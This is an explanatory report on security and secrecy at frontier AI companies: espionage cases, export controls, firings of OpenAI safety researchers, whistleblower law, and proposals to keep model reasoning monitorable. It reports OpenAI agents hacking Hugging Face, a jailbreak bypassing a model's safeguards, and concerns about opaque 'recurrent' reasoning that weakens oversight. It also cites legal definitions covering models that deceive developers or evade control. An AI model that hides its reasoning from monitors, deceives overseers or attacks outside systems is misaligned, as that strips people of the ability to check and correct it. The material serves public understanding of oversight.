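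Prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, with one count of using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found the recorder on 30 September 2026, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room that Alfozan had no authority to use. OpenAI then installed a camera, which filmed him going into the room and checking behind the television, according to the criminal complaint as reported in KSAT's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).

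Federal authorities arrested Alfozan on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him. The company said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. When the Justice Department announced the arrest, the FBI director said the recorder was meant to capture talk about the company's "super intelligence technology", and the director of national intelligence spoke of "foreign threats". The complaint does not state why Alfozan wanted the recordings.

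Prosecutors later said they had found hundreds of audio files on his computer, dozens of them from OpenAI meetings in September, and that he had uploaded some to Dropbox, according to Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei* reports that at least one recording was of a meeting between OpenAI and a foreign government. Metz and Mekelburg's *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* reports that prosecutors also said a member of the Saudi royal family had been trying to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia.

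Alfozan has pleaded not guilty and denies stealing trade secrets for Saudi Arabia. One of his lawyers called the allegations "wholly out of character" and noted that he is not charged with theft or with acting as a foreign agent. The defence describes him as an over-curious tinkerer and says the government has shown no evidence that he worked for Saudi intelligence.

In November prosecutors told the court they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. A week later one of them said investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer. Both statements can be true, because he could have had the material without stealing it. Judge Alex Tse granted bail on 24 November, requiring a $1 million bond, an ankle monitor and a curfew. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said, as quoted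 in The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. The trial should begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

Ding copied files, and prosecutors say that Alfozan recorded meetings. Neither case involved a stranger coaxing secrets out of an unsuspecting employee. A company is more likely to stop copying and recording by monitoring uploads and sweeping its offices than by warning staff about playgrounds. The cases do give the training some support, because it teaches staff to be suspicious of attractive offers, and prosecutors say that outsiders courted both men. The lack of a case about coaxing is also only weak evidence that coaxing is rare, since a conversation leaves no file for investigators to find and the employee may never realize what happened.

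OpenAI began its training before Alfozan's arrest, but his case could make employees take the warnings more seriously.

### Access by nationality

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic about its two most powerful models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. From then on, Anthropic needed a licence to send either model to any other country or to release it to any "foreign person", including one in the United States, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. US export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country as an export, so the licence requirement also covered foreign staff working in San Francisco.

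Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for all customers. Fortune (2026) reported that the order also covered Anthropic's non-citizen employees, who lost access too. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

The department reportedly acted after Amazon told the government about a jailbreak that bypassed Mythos 5's safeguards. RANE (2026) says this raised concern in the White House about Chinese access to the model. If that account is right, the order was not a response to a leak by an employee. Cutting off Anthropic's foreign staff would not have fixed the safeguards and may have removed some of the people able to fix them. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after two weeks of negotiation. The settlement applied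 only to those two models, so the government could impose similar controls on others.

The wording of such a rule determines whether it covers permanent residents of the United States, who are foreign nationals but not foreign persons under the export regulations. The letter referred to foreign persons, but Anthropic's public statement, which the law firm Greenberg Traurig summarized, referred to foreign nationals. Ding became a permanent resident in 2021, before he began copying files, and Alfozan has been one since 2020, so only a rule about foreign nationals would have covered them. Such a rule would also have covered many of the researchers the companies depend on. The Journal reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all employ large numbers of foreign nationals, and that China supplies much of the world's top AI talent.

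Homeland Security News Wire cites a report by The Information that the administration had earlier floated a broader restriction, which would have barred foreign employees of US AI companies from frontier models. Industry objections reportedly kept it out of an executive order in June. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, issued a week before the letter to Anthropic, was milder. It directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to help willing companies secure their most advanced models, and listed help with vetting personnel as one possibility.

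The article proposes that the government publish a framework for vetting foreign staff according to risk, especially those with access to unreleased models, weights, source code and evaluations. Such vetting would be fairer than excluding people by nationality, and more useful to a company that wants to keep its researchers. But a check at hiring can miss someone who changes later. Ding began copying files three years after he joined Google. Aviv Nahum, who runs a start-up that sells tools for detecting insider risk, told the Journal that companies traditionally verify a person's identity and then trust what the person does.

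Rules based on nationality could affect safety testing more than most other work. Before releasing a model, a developer may test whether it can help someone build a chemical or biological weapon or break into computer systems. Homeland Security News Wire warns that such a test could release controlled information to whoever runs it. A cautious company might therefore give the work only to people whom the export rules do not restrict. Its foreign safety researchers would then know less about the most dangerous failures, and colleagues who wanted their opinion would have to ask whether describing the result counted as an export. The same question would arise when talking to foreign researchers outside the company. The loss of access at Anthropic in June lasted about two and a half weeks, and the company has not said how the loss affected safety work.

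### Telling researchers from spies

Suppose a woman at a conference introduces herself to an OpenAI employee as a postdoctoral researcher working on monitorability. She asks whether the company's newest model still writes its reasoning in readable form, whether training ever rewarded the model for how that reasoning looked, and which attempts to fix the problem failed. The answers would be useful both for a safety paper and to a competitor.

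If a spy would ask exactly the same questions, then hearing them should not change the employee's estimate that she is one. Say that one in a thousand strangers who ask such things at conferences is a spy, a number invented for the example. It is still one in a thousand after she has spoken. The employee then has to weigh the harm of telling a spy against the good of telling a researcher. If p is the probability that she is a spy, L the loss if a spy gets the answer and B the benefit if a researcher gets it, silence is the better choice when

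pL > (1 − p)B, or L/B > (1 − p)/p

With p at one in a thousand, the loss would have to be more than 999 times the benefit. Revealing a training method that took years to develop might well meet that test, but revealing that a published monitoring technique did not work on a new model probably would not. On these numbers, an employee who has only the questions to judge by should think mainly about what the answer would reveal.

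Employees have personal reasons to be cautious when talking to outsiders, because they risk discipline for a leak while the benefit of a better paper goes to the whole field. The reported training also encourages them to say nothing, because its stories are about spies. A trainer who wanted a more balanced response could include a story in which the curious stranger is a graduate student rather than a spy.

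There is a little evidence that staff have become guarded. Miao Hong, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told the New York Post that he had repeatedly seen people ask AI company employees for inside information, and that the employees avoid talking about it. The father of an Anthropic employee said that his son and his son's colleagues hardly discuss work after hours, and that his son finds it hard to know whom to trust at parties or when dating. World Journal relays both accounts. But neither man mentions safety researchers or compares the present with an earlier time, and the father also blames people's interest in his son's employer and wealth. Some people who approach staff are probably looking for investment tips, which would make employees wary even if there were no spies.

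Employees can tell people they know from strangers, so an employee can be guarded with the postdoctoral researcher and still talk openly to an old friend at Redwood Research. If the chance that the friend is a spy is one in a hundred thousand, silence makes sense only if the harm from telling a spy would be about a hundred thousand times the benefit of telling a friend. This is a good reply in the case of established researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had a public record of safety work and contacts at several companies, so nobody at OpenAI had to guess who he was.

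But familiarity doesn't prove honesty. The spy at the playground comes back regularly to become familiar, and Alfozan's colleagues at OpenAI knew him. Better evidence would take years to build and be hard to fake, such as a body of published research or several trusted people who have worked with the person. Even an honest friend may repeat what they hear to someone less careful.

The reply also doesn't help newcomers. The postdoctoral researcher has few publications and no old friends at OpenAI, and she can only acquire them if someone talks to her first. If employees talk only to people they already know, the existing network survives but becomes harder to join. Academics outside San Francisco, who already hear less, would lose most.

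An employee who can't tell whether someone asking questions is a researcher or a spy could ask for the questions by email, then check what the company allows. A researcher loses little by agreeing. A spy with a well-prepared identity might also agree, so this doesn't establish who is asking, but it gives someone a chance to remove company secrets from the answer. It works only if someone at the company is responsible for approving such answers and replies before the answer is out of date.

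## OpenAI's dismissals over contact with outside researchers, 2024 and 2026

OpenAI dismissed the safety researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 and told staff that he had leaked information. In the autumn of 2026 it dismissed three more, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, and said they had mishandled sensitive information. All four deny leaking. Three of the four had consulted outsiders about safety as part of their work, and say that OpenAI's norms at the time allowed it.

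### Aschenbrenner's memo and the document he shared

Aschenbrenner was an early member of OpenAI's superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems more capable than people. He gave his account of his dismissal in a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

He said he wrote an internal memo in 2023 arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. He gave it to a few colleagues and a couple of the company's leaders, who mostly called it helpful. A few weeks later, after a major security incident, he also sent it to a couple of board members. By his account, the leaders were very unhappy about that, and human resources gave him a formal warning. He said someone in that department told him it was racist to worry about spying by the Chinese Communist Party.

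The leaking charge concerned a different document, in which he had brainstormed the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can. He removed a reference to a future computing cluster, then sent the document to three outside researchers for comment. It still contained a link to internal slides, but the link did not work for people outside the company. He told Patel that sharing safety ideas in this way was "totally normal at OpenAI at the time".

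When Aschenbrenner pressed OpenAI to say what was confidential, it pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He answers that this was already public, because OpenAI had announced the superalignment team a couple of months earlier with a four-year planning horizon. The dates match, since four years from 2023 is 2027. But a company could reasonably regard a private expectation that AGI will arrive by then as more sensitive than a public goal of solving a research problem within four years. It is hard to tell how much the line gave away without seeing the document.

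OpenAI found the document by searching Aschenbrenner's digital records. Before that, a lawyer had asked him about his views on AGI, whether the government should be involved in it, whether his team was loyal to the company, and what he did in November 2023, when the board briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive. Aschenbrenner was one of the few employees who had not signed a letter supporting Altman. OpenAI also complained that he had discussed government control of AGI with outsiders, including someone at a think tank, and that he had not been forthcoming, since he could not at first remember whom he had sent the document to.

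He says OpenAI told him he would have received only a warning for the document if he had not already had one for the memo. Many employers punish a second offence more severely than a first, so this alone doesn't show that the leaking charge was a pretext. The first warning is harder to justify. Patel remarked in the interview that a board is supposed to check whether the company is following its mission, and that it is odd to treat board members as outsiders.

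OpenAI did not respond to Transformer's request for comment for *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, but it told Business Insider that the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised did not lead to his departure. OpenAI's case about the document is known only from his retelling. *OpenAI 8: The Right to Warn*, a commentary from the same month, warns that his story may leave things out or get them wrong. He was free to tell it because he had turned down equity worth nearly a million dollars, which OpenAI offered on the condition that he sign an exit agreement.

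OpenAI dismissed a second researcher, Pavel Izmailov, at the same time. He had worked on the superalignment team before moving to reasoning models. The Information, a technology news site, broke the story but could not establish what either man had leaked. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that the dismissals followed an internal investigation. Futurism's *OpenAI Fires Researchers for Leaking Information* reports that the company was already advertising for an "insider risk investigator" by mid-January 2024.

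Joshua Achiam, then a researcher at OpenAI, described the prevailing understanding in a post that June. He wrote that company leaders had always let staff voice worries about AI risk in public and asked only that they not share confidential information. He was criticizing an open letter that asked companies not to retaliate against staff who disclosed such information as a last resort. Aschenbrenner could claim to have followed the rule Achiam described, because he had taken out what he thought was confidential and OpenAI objected to something else.

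### Proposals to keep reasoning readable

The 2026 case began with an argument about how models should be built. An ordinary language model passes its input through a stack of layers, perhaps a hundred in a large model, and then produces a word or part of a word. If a problem needs more steps than that, the model can write an intermediate result into its chain of thought, read it back and run through the layers again. A person or another AI system can read these intermediate results to check what the model is doing.

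In a recurrent design, the model runs some of its layers several times before it writes anything. Suppose it has L layers and runs a block of b of them r times. The number of layers of processing between one written word and the next is then

D = L + (r − 1)b

Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* gives an example of a model with four layers in which the middle two run three times, so the model runs 4 + 2 × 2 = 8 layers per word. This is twice as much unwritten work per word as it would do without the repeats. If a designer had the middle layers repeat many more times, the model could in principle plan at length and write down only its conclusion. "Neuralese" is the nickname for reasoning that stays as long lists of numbers, which researchers mostly cannot read.

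Before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak co-led the 2025 paper that urged companies to preserve monitorability. Wang was a co-author, and so was Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, according to Constantin (2026) in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*. These co-authors later disagreed about OpenAI's model.

In the summer of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research proposed that companies avoid more opaque designs. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, under which companies would agree not to pursue designs that stop people from seeing a model's written reasoning. Balesni told The Wall Street Journal that he discussed this proposal with a board member and a senior executive. He said he also sent a version without company secrets to Greenblatt, with whom OpenAI had authorized him to speak.

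Such an agreement needs a way for outsiders to check that companies are keeping it. Redwood Research's *proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* calls for companies to report regularly, with outside verification, how far their architectures let a model reason without writing the reasoning down or let copies of a model communicate unseen. It suggests measuring this with "opaque serial depth", a Google DeepMind concept that Redwood adapted in *an operationalization of opaque serial depth*. Redwood's version is a rough guide to how many successive steps of thought a model can take without putting them into words. The D in the formula above is a simplified version of the same idea.

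Under Redwood's proposal, a company would have to publish enough about its architecture for outside scientists to judge the risk, and architecture is one of the secrets companies guard most closely. *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* suggests making a company's internal use of a model depend on tests of how well people can audit and monitor it. If supporters of hidden reasoning are right that it does no harm to oversight, their models should pass. This rule would probably reveal less than Redwood's, because a company could report the test result without explaining how the model works, though outsiders would then have to trust the test.

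Balesni's proposal could be discussed without revealing secrets, because the general idea of recurrence is in published research. But the proposal becomes urgent only if a company is building a recurrent model. An outsider would naturally want to ask whether one was, and an OpenAI employee with permission to discuss the proposal might not have had permission to answer.

### Korbak and the METR inquiry

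While Balesni worked on the proposal, Korbak was helping outsiders investigate the July attack in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had agreed to work with METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, but people inside the company disagreed over how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property. Korbak says he worried that METR would get too little access. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry and made Korbak its main technical contact.

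METR then hired Greenblatt on contract to help read the agents' logs, so he was working on an authorized investigation of OpenAI's agents while also campaigning for companies to avoid opaque designs. If Korbak wrote to him in August about how well people could follow an agent's reasoning, the message might have been part of the investigation, the campaign or both. They sent some of their messages over Signal, which lets users set messages to disappear.

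The dismissed researchers later wrote that nothing like the Hugging Face investigation had happened before, and that OpenAI was developing its internal policies as the work went on. According to Financial Express, they also said Korbak believed he was acting within the company's policies and norms when he talked to the evaluators, which he did partly to build trust. Their account is plausible for a new kind of inquiry. It also means that he and his managers may have had different ideas about what the job allowed without realizing it.

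### The Astra story

On 1 September 2026 The Information reported, in *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*, that a new technique had improved Astra, OpenAI's forthcoming model, but would leave less of the model's thinking visible. Other outlets said the technique was "recurrent depth".

Pachocki called the reporting "confused" in a post on X, though he too was concerned about a race to build models that nobody can monitor. He said the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. As Astral Codex Ten explains the argument, safety depends on how much processing happens between written words, and a company could have reached the same depth by adding ordinary layers, which nobody had complained about in earlier models.

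The argument is sound about depth, since an ordinary model with a thousand layers would have as much room for unwritten reasoning as a hundred-layer model that looped ten times. But outsiders had to take Pachocki's figure on trust, and a modest increase in depth might still matter. According to *Caution*, an opinion column in Mint, OpenAI itself wrote that its ability to monitor Astra had "decreased" from the previous model, and the company had limited the use of recurrence to keep the reasoning readable. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) reported that some experts saw Astra as a step towards opaque reasoning, while Pachocki said OpenAI was committed to keeping the chain of thought interpretable.

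Within nine days of the article, a senator's office was treating a detail of the secret architecture as a matter of public safety. In a letter dated 9 September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked what OpenAI had done to assess whether "recurrent depth" and "opaque recurrence" would affect its oversight of its agents.

OpenAI had good reason to be angry about the leak, because a competitor could learn from it that recurrence worked well enough to use in a leading model. Even Pachocki's reply revealed something, but a bound on the depth is a useful form of disclosure because it gives outsiders some information about safety without revealing to competitors which layers repeat, how often, or how OpenAI trained them. A company could routinely disclose such figures and let an auditor check them, without waiting for a newspaper report to force it to.

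### The leak investigation

Within weeks of the article, an OpenAI official announced internally that the company was investigating the leak. Its security investigators called in Balesni, Korbak, Wang and others. According to The Wall Street Journal, the company suspected Balesni, Korbak and Wang of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal designs of its models. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him.

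The investigators asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt. About a week later, OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them. In a post on X reproduced by The Indian Express (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a guard then took his badge and walked him out.

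OpenAI confirmed on 1 October that it had parted ways with three people, without naming them. It told the news agency AFP that they had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (The Standard, *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*).

Balesni and Korbak say OpenAI's leaders cited the disappearing messages as one reason for dismissing them. Korbak calls the setting a "basic security best practice" that people throughout Silicon Valley use. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had not approved the use of Signal, but using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

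Disappearing messages make sense to someone worried about hackers, since a thief who takes the phone finds less on it. But they also remove the record that an investigator would need and that an innocent employee could use in their own defence. Once the timer has run out, a chat may show that two people were in contact but little about what they said. That looks suspicious to a company looking for the source of a leak, even if they discussed only the public parts of a proposal.

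### The letter and OpenAI's reply

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes their claim that they had acted "within the working norms of the time". They denied being the source of The Information's story and said they did not believe they had dealt with outside parties beyond what their work required. They wrote that board members and top executives had known about the outside contact, and that Balesni had checked with his managers throughout and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

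They recommended that OpenAI keep its public promise to place outside safety auditors inside the company and not use the dismissals as an excuse to back out. They also recommended that it keep its models monitorable and support open discussion between its safety researchers and those elsewhere. They asked it to explain clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in his newsletter, thezvi.

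Each of the three says OpenAI gave a different reason for the dismissal. The table lists their statements to The Wall Street Journal, on X and in the letter, alongside OpenAI's public comments on the same points.

| Researcher | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer | OpenAI's public comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, and use of unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job, and nobody told him what he had done wrong | Signal was not approved, but was not the sole reason |
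| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organizations | He had permission and never shared company secrets | As for Korbak on Signal; nothing specific on what he shared |
| Wang | Repeated access to an executive's email | Old access from recruiting work that IT failed to remove; she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it | The access itself was not the problem |

Wang's case doesn't fit the others well because the reason she reports for her dismissal has nothing to do with consulting outsiders, although the investigators had also asked about her contact with one. She says that she asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year earlier, that her phone mixed the executive's messages with her own, and that she shared the email with nobody. If the access was not the problem, OpenAI presumably objected to something she did with it, but the company has not said what.

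OpenAI's research leaders replied in a note on 9 October. They said that a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that it had uncovered a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They stood by the dismissals, denied that these had anything to do with raising safety concerns or speaking out, and said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They also promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, which suggests that they did not see the conduct of the three that way.

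The note accepted much of what the letter asked for. The research leaders said OpenAI was finalizing contracts with outside safety assessors and would embed them in the company. They also said that keeping models monitorable required the whole industry, including OpenAI, to commit to it. They praised the three for their contributions and their willingness to challenge ideas. OpenAI also told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, NPR report carried by KJZZ, 2026).

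The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that he believed OpenAI had dismissed him because he spent months warning about losing the ability to monitor agents' thinking. Balesni said the company had dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. He invited OpenAI to write to them directly with any specific concern and predicted that it would not.

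### What remains unproven

Nobody has publicly shown who told The Information about Astra. Investigators put to Balesni the suspicion that an employee had told Greenblatt about the architecture and Greenblatt had then told a reporter. All three researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt says he never shares such information with reporters. In its public statements, OpenAI accuses the three of mishandling information but does not say they were the article's source.

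The article could have had another source. Staff at several companies were discussing opaque designs that summer, and if details of Astra were in OpenAI's widely readable code repository, many people might have been able to describe the technique. This doesn't clear anyone, but it means that a person's interest in monitorability is weak evidence that they were the source.

There is also no proof that the three did anything seriously wrong, or that OpenAI's stated reason was a pretext. The known facts are compatible with several explanations. Investigators may have found evidence that someone had passed secret design details to Greenblatt, and OpenAI may have kept it private. Or the investigators may have found lesser breaches, such as work talk on an unapproved app, and managers who already found the three difficult may have decided not to forgive them. Or the company may have wanted its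 critics gone and used the leak as an excuse.

Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that OpenAI's reasons looked like pretexts because they were weak and differed from person to person, even though the company dismissed all three at the same hour. The simultaneous meetings show that OpenAI treated the three as one case. But investigators looking into one leak can find that each person committed a different offence, and holding the meetings at the same time prevents one person from warning the others.

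The researchers' public statements also count somewhat against the idea that OpenAI dismissed them simply for their opinions. On 10 September Balesni posted that he worked at OpenAI and thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill everyone. Korbak wrote the next day that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy to be allowed to say so. That summer, Wang and more than a thousand other employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for slower AI development, and no mass dismissals of signatories have been reported.

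However, the three did more than sign letters. As a commenter quoted by Mowshowitz points out, between them they were central to the METR inquiry, the proposed monitorability agreement and the campaign to slow AI development. A company that tolerates its employees' opinions could still resent those who give outsiders more influence over its decisions. Showing that this motivated the dismissals would require internal messages or sworn testimony, and neither is public.

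OpenAI's silence about the details is weak evidence for either side. The company says it generally keeps employment matters private, and Mowshowitz grants that a company can have legal, ethical and practical reasons not to explain a dismissal. Privacy is a poor reason to withhold the details from the dismissed employees themselves, but OpenAI may have other reasons. If it still doesn't know who leaked, it may not want to show suspects how much it has learned, and its lawyers may expect a lawsuit.

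### Evidence of a chilling effect

The three wrote in their letter that communications about the dismissals had left former colleagues afraid to speak up or to work in ways that had been normal at OpenAI a week earlier. They said employees no longer knew which activities were allowed, especially when working with outside experts. According to Wang, the message to staff was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why".

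Former OpenAI employees who were not involved agreed. One of them, Pamela Mishkin, called the dismissals an effort to undermine companies' safety commitments and said they would discourage dissent. Mowshowitz expected the same effect, and argued that OpenAI could undo the damage only by convincing employees that safety advocacy played no part in the decision.

All of this evidence is testimony or prediction. The dismissed researchers are parties to the dispute, and most of the outside commentators already distrusted the company. Mowshowitz noted that nobody at OpenAI had commented on the dispute, but staff may have kept quiet out of fear, discretion or a belief that the company was right. METR, which could say whether OpenAI's staff had become harder to talk to, declined to comment on the dismissals.

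Nobody has published a count that would directly show the effect of the dismissals. A researcher could ask outside organizations how many drafts OpenAI staff commented on in the three months before October 2026 and the three months after, and compare the figures with those for Anthropic and Google DeepMind over the same period. The comparison would help separate the effects of the dismissals from those of other causes, such as OpenAI's counter-espionage training or the arrest of an employee for bugging a conference room a day after the letter came out. An anonymous staff survey would be even better, but it would need questions about actual conversations as well as feelings.

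Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI in April 2024, made a similar complaint later that year. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI*, he told Fortune of a "chilling effect" on people at OpenAI who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and he blamed the growing influence of the company's communications and lobbying staff. He was talking about publication, not private contact, but his remark is a reason not to assume that OpenAI was fully open before the dismissals.

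Still, there is a good reason to expect some effect, particularly on the people who talk to outsiders most. Let q be the chance that the company later judges any one outside conversation to be a breach. If the conversations are independent, an employee who has n of them in a year faces a probability of at least one such judgment of

1 − (1 − q)^n

Suppose q is one in a thousand, a figure invented for illustration. An engineer who discusses work with outsiders five times a year runs a risk of about 0.5%. A contact person like Korbak, who might exchange 200 messages with an evaluator, runs a risk of about 18%. Real judgments are not independent, since a manager who approves of one message will probably approve of similar ones. But the calculation shows why unclear rules are riskiest for staff whose job is to cooperate with outsiders. They can't reduce the risk much by talking less without doing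 the job badly, so they need to know in advance what counts as a breach.

### Where permitted consultation ended

Aschenbrenner and Balesni each say they removed what they considered sensitive from their own safety document, then gave it to outsiders for feedback. Both say this was normal at OpenAI. In 2024 the company said afterwards what Aschenbrenner should have removed, but in 2026 it has not said publicly whether Balesni's document contained anything sensitive or whether it objected to other conversations.

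If Balesni's account is right, he had stronger protection than Aschenbrenner, because OpenAI had authorized him to speak to Greenblatt, whereas Aschenbrenner relied on custom. But permission to speak to a person may not cover every subject, and permission to share a text may not cover a follow-up question about it. An employee with approval for both the recipient and the topic could still break a rule by using an unapproved channel. Korbak had clear authority to talk to METR, but OpenAI objected that he used Signal for some of those conversations.

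The two cases also differ in how much OpenAI explained. When Aschenbrenner asked which line was confidential, OpenAI told him, and he published the answer and argued that the line was harmless. Mowshowitz thinks this made OpenAI look worse and may have influenced how it handled the 2026 dismissals. If so, the company learned to explain less, which protects it from embarrassment but leaves the remaining staff without an example of what not to share. In 2024, employees could at least read that OpenAI considered a planning date too sensitive to share, and avoid sharing such dates themselves.

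Aschenbrenner did not oppose secrecy. He had written the security memo and complained publicly about party gossip. But he saw no conflict in sending a safety document to three outside researchers, because he distinguished the details of how to build a model from general thinking about how to prepare for it. By 2026 that distinction was harder to draw. Whether a model's architecture hides its reasoning is a general safety question, but answering it for Astra would reveal a detail of how OpenAI had built the model.

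In its note of 9 October, OpenAI did not address the request to set out how employees may work with outside safety organizations. It said only that many of its researchers already did so productively. Useful rules would have to cover who receives a message, what it contains and which channel it is sent through, and name someone who can approve a borderline case within a day or two. They would also have to list the subjects that are off limits, as Anthropic did that autumn when it excluded model architectures from what its staff should share with METR. Employees would then know what they could share, though under a rule like Anthropic's they still could not have told Greenblatt whether Astra used recurrence.

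## What the law protects when staff disclose safety concerns

Whistleblower laws may protect an employee who breaks a company's confidentiality rules. They bar employers from punishing staff who report certain things to certain people, and they override contracts that would forbid such reports. Legislators wrote most of these laws to cover reports of lawbreaking, but much of what worries AI safety researchers is legal. California dealt with part of this problem in 2025, a year after a public dispute over what OpenAI asked departing staff to sign.

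### OpenAI's exit agreements and the right to warn

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company wanted him to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticize it. He refused, risking nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned, and OpenAI backed down when the press covered the story, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. In May 2024, the company told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from their non-disparagement terms, unless both sides had agreed not to disparage each other, and removed the clause from its standard departure papers.

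These changes left confidentiality obligations in place. A former employee could now call OpenAI reckless, which a non-disparagement clause would forbid even if the criticism relied on public facts. But they still could not describe an unpublished test result, even a flattering one, to a friend at another lab, because confidentiality clauses cover unpublished facts.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The signatories objected that sweeping secrecy terms kept them from speaking up about risks. They also found existing whistleblower law of little use, as Sayidali and colleagues explain, because it protects people who report lawbreaking and the dangers they had in mind were still legal. They asked AI companies to commit to four things:

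- no agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no loss of vested pay for critics
- a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation
- a culture of open criticism, in which staff may raise concerns about risk publicly as long as they protect trade secrets
- no retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

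Only the last of these, which Joshua Achiam objected to, would have let staff publish company secrets. The signatories wanted to be able to warn people, and did not ask to discuss ordinary research results with colleagues elsewhere.

### Who may report what under SB 53

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, applies to companies that have used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model, or have started training one that will. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue have extra duties. As of January 2026, LawAI's legal analysis *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only xAI and OpenAI as publicly known to qualify, and only OpenAI as above the revenue threshold. Newer models have probably added companies to that list.

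The strongest protection is for "covered employees". The Labor Code, as reproduced by FindLaw, defines them as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include harm from a stolen or uncontrolled model. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. LawAI thinks most employees whose work relates to safety are probably covered, but a court could limit the group to the team that handles catastrophic risks. An engineer who trains models and happens to notice a problem may therefore not be covered.

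A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe one of two things. One is that the company has broken SB 53's rules on transparency. The other is that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the company's work will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

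- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

LawAI worries that employees will hesitate because nobody can easily calculate whether a new kind of risk meets this test. New York's whistleblower law, by contrast, covers significant harm to even one person.

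The employee may report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list leaves out journalists and outside researchers, and LawAI notes that the law does not explicitly protect public disclosure even when danger is imminent.

Employees who are not covered can use California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking to a government agency or to someone in the company with authority to deal with it. SB 53 expanded what they can report by creating new legal duties. A large developer must now publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, so any employee can report a company that violates its framework. Large developers also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Developers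 of any size under the law must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

California's law does not protect contractors who disclose safety concerns. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists the removal of contractors among the changes to the bill, along with an exemption for misleading statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. AI companies often hire contractors to attack their models or test them for dangerous abilities, so the law leaves out some of the people most likely to find a serious failure. According to LawAI, evaluation firms are not protected either, even when they help a government investigation.

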